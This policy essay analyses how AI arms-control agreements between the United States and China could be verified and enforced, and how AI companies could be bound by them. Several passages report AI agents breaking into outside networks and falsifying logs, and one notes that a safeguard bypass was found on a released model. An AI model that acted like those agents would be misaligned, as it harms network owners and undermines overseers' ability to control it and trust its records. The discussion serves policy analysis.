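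| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since the early 1970s: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on spying |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, for example, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

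The two papers explain a case that matters for AI differently. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. By 1972, military missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so the two were easier to tell apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make limits on a weapon easier to check by changing how they build and deploy it.

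Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because outsiders would have to look inside a system to learn what it is used for, and AI is spreading through both armed forces and industry. They advise governments to limit behaviour, which rivals can judge by its effects, although a victim would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* likewise expects future negotiators to address behaviour that could escalate a crisis. Limiting behaviour seems the right approach, but some kinds of behaviour are much easier to observe than others.

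### Evidence of a breach

Investigators can often tell which country fired a missile, but not whether a person approved the strike. Hacks and forgeries are harder to attribute, and the victim can usually show only that something forbidden happened.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the United States nor China has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement will work. Outsiders could sometimes infer a breach. For example, if 40 drones chose and hit 40 moving targets within three seconds, and spies knew of only one operator, that person could not have judged each target. If a drone struck while jamming had cut all its links, nobody approved the attack at that moment, but an officer could have approved the target an hour earlier. Inspectors would need to see the orders and the software to settle the question,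 and these would reveal how the army chooses its targets.

A pause before automatic retaliation is easier to check, because both sides' recordings, and perhaps a third country's radar, would show how long a ship waited before firing back. The ship's owner might claim it was shooting down a missile, which the agreement would allow, but the recordings should show what it fired at. However, the pause could be checked only after someone fired a first shot.

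If someone breaks into a network that an agreement puts off limits, the state that was attacked can collect the best evidence itself. But it may not notice the intruder for years, and publishing the evidence would reveal something about its defences. Inspecting the suspected attacker would mean letting a rival examine an intelligence agency's hacking tools, which no government would allow.

A leader shown in a forged video knows at once that he never said the words, but tracing the forger requires records from platforms and AI companies, possibly in several countries. If the best evidence is a spy's report that a foreign agency paid for the video, the victim can seldom publish it.

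| Limit | Evidence of a breach | Who could collect it | What inspection would expose | Prospects for checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval of strikes | Orders, software and logs; attacks too fast for the known operators | Mainly the attacker; sometimes spies | Targeting methods, command posts, data links | Poor |
| Pause before automatic retaliation | Time between a shot and the reply | Both sides; third countries nearby | Little beyond sensor ranges and reaction times | Good after an incident |
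| Off-limits cyber targets | The intruder's code and traffic | The victim; owners of the servers the intruder used | The attacker's tools; the victim's defences | Fair for the breach, poor for the culprit |
| No impersonation of leaders | The forgery and the leader's denial | Anyone; platforms and AI companies for its origin | Covert operations, sources, users' data | Good for the breach, poor for the culprit |

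### Logs that stay sealed until an incident

A weapon could keep a record that its owner discloses only after an incident:

1. The weapon records each decision to fire, with the time, the type of target, the officer's approval and the software version.
2. It computes a hash from each entry and the previous hash, so anyone who later altered an entry would change every hash after it.
3. Every day the owner sends the rival the latest hash. A random number in each entry keeps the rival from guessing likely contents and testing the guess.
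4. After an incident, the owner hands over the entries for the relevant hour, and enough of the day's other hashes for the rival to check that everything matches.

The owner would reveal only one hour of one weapon's activity, not its whole method of fighting. The log could also show how long an officer had to decide.

The hashes prove that nobody changed the log later, but not that the original entries were true. Software could record an approval that no officer gave. The log could also be lost if the boat sank before sending a copy home.

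An owner might refuse to open the log. The agreement could treat this as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt in nuclear non-proliferation. But Iraq had a reason other than guilt to refuse inspectors, and its refusal contributed to a war. The parties should therefore agree beforehand exactly which entries a rival may demand. A neutral state could read the entries instead, if both sides trusted it and could keep each other's spies out.

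### Joint tests and firing locks

Officers from both sides could put an autonomous boat through staged encounters and see whether it gave way and held its fire. To keep the boat's sensors secret, its owner could show the other side only the path the boat took. The trials could miss rare failures, since a boat that misbehaved in 3% of encounters would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row. Software can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars that fully controlled their emissions only when they detected laboratory conditions. The owner could also replace the boat's software after the trials.

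In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could deliberately make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks, separate hardware or decisions that people can audit. One example would be a separate lock that releases a weapon only when it receives an officer's code. Inspectors would examine only the lock, so they would learn little about targeting, and engineers could still update the targeting software every week. Many American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s.

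An army could still give the codes to a computer, and inspectors would find that hard to detect. Removing the locks instead would require opening thousands of weapons. That would take far longer than sending out an update, and many more people would know about it.

### Proofs that reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind man who doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A woman who sees the colours can tell him each time whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. He is soon convinced that the balls differ, but never learns which one is red.

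A navy could prove mathematically that every shot in a sealed log came at least ten seconds after an officer's valid code, without revealing the officer or the target. The missile sensor of 1987 similarly let one fact be checked while keeping everything else secret.

The proof would rely on the weapon's log, so if the weapon recorded a false approval, the navy could produce a valid proof of a false claim. No proof could show that a person entered the code, or that the navy had no unlogged weapons. Proving what a large AI model computed also takes far more computing power than running the model, so these proofs are better suited to simple rules about codes and times.

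### Relying on intelligence agencies

Governments can spy on a rival without its permission. They used spies to check the interwar naval treaties, and both spies and satellites to check the missile limits of 1972. Satellites can't see software settings, so agencies checking limits on AI would depend more on intercepted orders and people inside the rival's programmes. Such sources are easier to find in an open society, and American officials already thought during the Cold War that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage.

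A government that reveals evidence gathered by spying may lose its source. If it keeps the evidence secret, it could know about a violation but be unable to convince its allies. Relying heavily on spying would also weaken any agreement to keep command networks off limits.

### Promises that nobody can check

A state may keep some promises without any inspectors. In the invented example, a state that gained less than 5 from successful cheating would still end up worse off than if it had not tried. A promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is probably one of these, because leaders give up so little by keeping it.

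The history of biological weapons shows that the two sides of an agreement may see their interests differently. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents stop, and is reluctant to accuse them because it wants to protect the process. This objection is strong when a pledge requires a real sacrifice, but weak when the United States would avoid the prohibited action anyway.

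A pledge of the second kind can still be useful. It gives a government a reason to write clear orders, and it gives officers and programmers grounds to refuse contrary ones. The rival also learns what to expect. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, according to War on the Rocks.

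Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that states with informal understandings sometimes turn to lightly monitored agreements when unrest or a change of leadership makes the future uncertain. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which came two months before President Biden left office, seems to fit this pattern, although one case is weak evidence. The Shenzhen understanding would do more good if the two governments wrote it down, because officers can't follow a rule they have never seen.

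A promise not to impersonate the commander of a rival's nuclear forces is a good candidate for a pledge that can't be verified, because a country that broke it could become the target of a mistaken response. A promise to require human approval for every conventional strike is a poor candidate, because an army losing to faster drones could drop the rule overnight and gain a great deal. Its rival would be unwise to rely on the promise without locks that enforce the rule and logs that record approvals.

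## How could agreements between states bind AI companies?

A treaty binds the governments that join it, and each government must then bind its companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with criminal penalties and inspections of private plants, while the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The United States and China have no agreement that does either of these things for AI. The United States relies mainly on a voluntary accord, and neither country clearly requires developers to report an incident abroad within hours.

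### Why companies are a separate problem

Governments ran the projects that built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies hold the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China may even have more extensive access to these models than the US government does, because it may have stolen them. A US president who promised China to keep AI within some limit would have to rely on the companies to report how close they were to that limit.

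Better relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other. A company can also cause an international incident before its own government hears of it, as AI agents showed in 2026 when they broke into outside networks.

### The chemical model

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies through the governments that join it. Each government has to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to develop or produce chemical weapons, and has to apply that law to its citizens abroad. It also names a national authority, which passes companies' declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

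A company's obligations depend on the chemical and the amount. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A company has to declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and OPCW inspectors can visit any that makes more than 200 tonnes. The inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay for a day at most.

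The convention protects trade secrets. Inspectors can set their chemical analyser to recognize only listed substances, so it reveals little about a company's other products. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, but the company may then put away papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. No party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

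Applied to AI, this model would require the United States and China to make it a crime to exceed the agreed limits, even for engineers who moved abroad to do so. Each country would name one authority to receive declarations of chips and large training runs. Inspectors would work for the parties jointly, not for the companies they inspected.

An AI company's secrets would be harder to protect than a chemical plant's, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Inspectors would therefore have to work on the company's premises, with tools that revealed only whether a training run had broken the rules. Five days' notice of an inspection would be far too long, because a developer can delete a model and its logs in minutes, whereas a banned chemical can leave traces in a plant's pipes. Inspectors would have to depend on records that the developer couldn't alter.

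American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that may threaten national security. If both countries copied that exception into an AI agreement, either could refuse most inspections, since both regard frontier AI as a matter of national security.

Lists of dangerous things also go out of date. Britain says Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, when it was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The convention still banned it, because it forbids any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, and the parties added Novichoks to the lists in 2019. An AI agreement would need a general prohibition alongside its numerical limits, and a much faster way to update those limits.

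### The space model

A state isn't generally responsible for companies it doesn't direct, but it can be responsible for letting them do harm. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia. But the smelter had polluted openly for years, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend.

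The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 explicitly makes each state responsible for its own companies' activities in space, which it must authorize and continually supervise. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which had not. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space, or whose territory someone launches it from, must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground. The victim doesn't have to prove fault.

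Supervision can still fail. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The regulator later fined the company $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit and the US government was responsible for them.

Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would need a licence to train or run a frontier model, even inside the company, and officials would supervise the model for as long as it ran. The developer's government would pay for damage abroad and could recover the money from the developer. Australia, for example, could bill the US government for damage by the OpenAI agent that it says breached its Medicare portal, without having to show that the US government had ordered or overlooked the agent's actions. This right to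 compensation may be the rule's main benefit for preventing war, because it gives an angry government something to demand other than revenge.

The parties would have to decide which state is responsible for an American model that a Brazilian company runs on chips in Malaysia. They would also have to decide who is responsible after a developer publishes a model's weights, since the developer's government can no longer supervise every copy. If a government owed money as soon as it admitted that an agent was its responsibility, it would have a reason to delay, so the agreement could reduce the payment for a state that gave a warning within hours.

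The damage could exceed what any insurer would cover. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Compensation after the fact therefore suits small accidents better than large ones. The chemical model fits limits on training better, because someone has to check those limits before any harm occurs.

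### What binds developers in late 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, keep a team that checks whether the controls work, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). It is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The promised precautions are sensible, but a foreign government could hardly rely on them, because a company that ignored them would break no law.

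Several laws have more force:

| Rules | Main requirement or power | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can test general-purpose models, order their withdrawal from the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of world revenue | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | Military systems |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
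| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Applies only in one state |
| China's rules on generative AI and network incidents | Developers undergo a security assessment before offering many public services | 4 hours for network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Models that stay inside a company |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's would be $1 million per violation.

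Government testers have little power over the release of AI models in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model even though the institute had not been able to test the final version properly.

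Lawsuits may make developers more careful, but they come much too late to calm a foreign government during a crisis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### A duty to report within hours

The planned US-China incident channel depends on companies reporting serious incidents to their own governments. China's deadlines are short enough, but its rules mainly concern harm to Chinese networks and don't clearly cover a Chinese agent that damages a foreign one. An American developer may have to report to officials in California and soon in New York, but no federal law requires anyone to pass the report to the people who would contact Beijing. OpenAI could probably have argued that July's attack didn't count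 under California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

Nuclear power shows that private companies can report much faster. An American nuclear plant must notify the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a treaty that obliges them to notify any country the radiation might reach. For AI, each country could name one office to take reports at any hour and require developers to call it as soon as they suspect an agent has got into someone else's system.

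A deadline that starts when the company notices would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI took about a week to recognize its own agents. The law should therefore also require every frontier developer to search its records and answer within a few hours when the national office circulates the technical details of an attack. Developers would have to keep those records where their agents couldn't reach them, since OpenAI's agents had falsified logs.

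Companies will also worry that a report could be used against them. A developer that California is suing over 80 incidents has little reason to report another voluntarily. Congress could bar prosecutors from using a report as evidence if it was filed promptly, but still let them prove the same facts in other ways. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the new Congress might support mandatory reporting to Congress. Those reports would help lawmakers, but a warning that has to reach Beijing the same day needs to go to an office that is always staffed.

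### Can companies restrain themselves?

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and would then pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable if less careful rivals would keep training anyway, but a pledge that doesn't apply when competitors are close does little to restrain a race.

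Seven months later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access", much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

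Evaluators inside a company can see things that outside testers miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the timeline supports its argument, since the behaviour had appeared inside OpenAI more than two months before the attack.

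OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access will be limited, but they can explain the limits publicly. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects the work to deepen. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but says that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, which seems right.

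Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's embedded evaluators had started work. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This unflattering finding became public, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail, partly because it might have shown competitors how to speed up. A rival government would want that detail, and Anthropic would have an even stronger reason to withhold it from that government.

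Developers have also slowed down voluntarily. Axios reports that Anthropic delayed its next model and that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Each company chose when to stop and when to resume. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI thinks Anthropic's lobbying is a better guide than its essays. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and made it harder for the government to block dangerous models. Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

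### Competition law

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to stop training together, they might break American competition law. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that courts could treat a joint pause the same way. Even a court that did weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers, who had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

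The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions, in which developers stop work after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The second column gives Felstead's assessment. In the last row, that assessment is about legal duties to pause in general.

| Version | Risk under competition law |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
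| Developers agree to pause together | High |
| Developers each hire the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but the result still resembles a joint restriction |
| The law requires developers to pause | Largely disappears |

Verification and penalties would make a joint pause more credible, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Unless the law requires the pause, the legally safest version for a company is therefore the one that gives competitors the least assurance.

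A treaty could remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law implementing it isn't conspiring with its competitors. Until then, the US competition authorities could publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption from antitrust law, since companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

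The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Both raise a fair concern about who should write the rules. But a limit that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most newcomers and would restrict Anthropic more than almost anyone.

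### When the government wants to go faster

A government can also be less cautious than its companies. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. They then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which jeopardized its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

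Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Lu Chuanying, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), thinks it is increasingly inadequate to assume that the state will only support or regulate the companies developing AGI. If governments take a more direct part, rivals will find it even harder to believe that a company acted alone.

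An AI agreement could also borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. A government that pressed a company to exceed a training limit would then itself be in breach, and national law could give the company a right to refuse. But the clause would have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon only if the agreement had also restricted autonomous weapons.

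Employees and evaluators would also need a way to report such pressure to someone other than their own government. They could go to the agreement's joint inspectors, but a government might prosecute them for revealing secrets. Each party would therefore have to change its secrecy laws to allow these reports, and intelligence agencies would surely resist that change.

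## What would happen if a party cheated or withdrew?

If one party cheated, the others could expose it, resume their own AI development, cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions, or attack its data centres. These responses take time, so an agreement works only if the others detect the cheating before the cheater has a lead they can't reverse. They could use most of these options against a small country, but few would be both fast enough and safe against the United States or China.

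### The race between detection and breakout

Breakout time, a term common in nuclear policy, is how long a party needs, once it decides to cheat, to gain an advantage the others can't reverse. American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from the two or three months they estimated at the time. That would give inspectors time to notice and governments time to react.

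Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a secret AI project in any given month. The chance that they miss it for twelve months is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If the project needs only four months, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If governments also need two months to respond, inspectors have to succeed two months earlier:

| Breakout time | Inspectors notice nothing | Inspectors notice nothing, or too late for a two-month response |
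| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 7% | 11% |
| 4 months | 41% | 64% |

If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a hidden cluster's breakout time could fall from twelve months to four in a single year. Inspectors would then have to raise their monthly chance of finding the cluster from 20% to 49% to keep the risk of missing it before breakout at 7%. Faster AI progress therefore weakens an agreement even if its inspections are as good as before.

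The example is also optimistic because it assumes that inspectors have a fresh chance of finding a secret project every month. If they miss a site in January, they may keep missing it. If half of all secret projects had a 40% monthly chance of discovery and the other half had none, about half would go unnoticed for a year.

A party could also openly break the agreement. If it expelled the inspectors from data centres with a million H100-equivalents, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month, a thousand times the main cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They considered decommissioning AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. They chose to keep the chips, so their agreement depends much more on quick enforcement.

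### Three agreements that states broke, and one they kept

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it by developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Much stronger evidence of the weapons programme came in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders privately, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia faced no sanctions for it and never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

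North Korea's case went differently because inspectors caught it early. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its plutonium didn't match its declaration. When the agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 it left on one day's notice, claiming that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. The United Nations doesn't recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and kept building more despite UN sanctions. Inspectors had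 given other governments fourteen years' warning before that test, but they never found a response that worked.

The dispute under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was over a Russian land-based cruise missile. American intelligence agencies followed its tests, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of exceeding the permitted range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and, 16 days later, tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Another reason for leaving was that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of this kind.

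The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has held much better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and neither they nor Russia has carried one out since. Cheating would have been hard to hide, because an atmospheric test spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. A cheater would also have gained little, since the treaty still allowed underground tests. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but they were too far behind for the superpowers to abandon the treaty over it. A cap on AI training would be harder to keep because a training run leaves no fallout, the cap would stop the work itself, and a country that is behind could catch up quickly.

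### Responses, from mild to severe

**Exposure.** In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Exposure worked in combination with an American refusal to conclude a new arms treaty until the dispute was resolved. But it took six years, and the radar was still unfinished during that time. Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, but a government that expects a decisive advantage within months may not care much about its reputation.

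A party could **suspend its own commitments**, which international law allows after another party's serious breach. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, and suspension doesn't threaten any state's territory. However, a state that stopped training while its rival cheated for four months would start four months behind. It could keep chips and staff ready to resume at once, but that would also shorten its own breakout time, which would worry the other parties.

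**Loss of access to chips or models.** Companies can cut off a customer's rented chips or access to a model within minutes, but chips in the cheater's own buildings keep working. Scher and colleagues mention two remedies left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. A kill switch could end a breakout without bombing, but either country might also be tempted to use it as a first move in a war over something else, since it would shut down the other side's economy along with its research. A licence that took 30 days to lapse would be less useful for a surprise attack, though a fast breakout might succeed in that time.

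**Sanctions.** Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, more than eight years after the first UN sanctions. Even if sanctions on a cheating AI power worked four times as fast, they would take two years. Sanctions are more useful as a threat before a country cheats, particularly if it depends on imported chips.

**Sabotage.** Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Sabotaging an AI project would likewise mostly delay it, which might be enough if governments used the time to arrange an inspection. Sabotage in response to a proven violation differs from sabotage as a standing threat, because the attacker can at least cite the rule that was broken.

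The other parties could respond with force. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. China, Russia and the United States could respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

### How the draft agreement would enforce its limits

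None of the public understandings between Washington and Beijing on AI includes a penalty. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or how the two countries would apply them.

Under the draft agreement, a party that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the complainant isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a "challenge inspection". Once the Council approves, the suspect has to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions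 or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A state may take them against parties and non-parties if it has "credible evidence" of a prohibited project. It must try milder measures first, except in an emergency. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules.

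Because the Council needs the consent of both the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. But a state doesn't need the Council's approval to attack. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and if the attacker is the United States or China, it can block a finding against itself then too. In a dispute between the two countries that matter most, the draft therefore makes an inspection harder to authorize than an air strike. This seems to be its worst flaw. Letting either country demand a few inspections a year without the other's consent could fix it.

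### Could enforcement start the war?

The strongest objection to the draft is that enforcing the agreement by force could cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government that had decided to break the agreement would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate, and an innocent government would feel entitled to retaliate. Either might also fear that the strike on its data centres was the start of a larger attack.

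False alarms about cheating could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it didn't. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. Inspections could clear up most of the false ones, which is another reason to make inspections easy to demand.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to set out when they may. They think the prospect of force is what deters cheating, and they want force used only as a last resort. Their reply is convincing if, as they believe, superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because even a major war would then be less dangerous. It is much weaker for an agreement whose main purpose is to avoid war. Such an agreement would do better to leave force out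 of its text and rely on a long breakout time and each side's ability to resume its own work. Governments could still use force, but the agreement would not encourage them to do so on disputed evidence.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not obviously an armed attack, and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined it.

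### The veto in the Security Council

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. It could therefore act against a small country that cheated, but not against either leading AI power or, in many cases, a country that one of the five wanted to protect. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

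The Iran agreement prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, which made the sanctions less effective. An AI agreement could use the same idea for milder measures. For example, a party could suspend chip sales to a suspect 30 days after filing a complaint, unless both members of the Executive Council agreed that the complaint was unfounded. The suspect could not block the suspension alone, though the complainant could abuse the process in a trade dispute.

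### Leaving openly, and never joining

A party to the draft could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. These terms would forbid what North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear technology. But a government is most likely to leave when it feels threatened, and few governments would give up their best technology then. Some would probably leave and keep their chips, or refuse to join at all.

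India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Such holdouts would threaten an AI cap more, because it stops the leaders from advancing while others catch up. Finke describes a country that starts far behind, buys enough chips to reach the cap and begins building a data centre. The parties might then abandon their limits to stay ahead. Countries outside the agreement could also host a party's secret project, much as data centres in Malaysia now rent American chips to Chinese companies.

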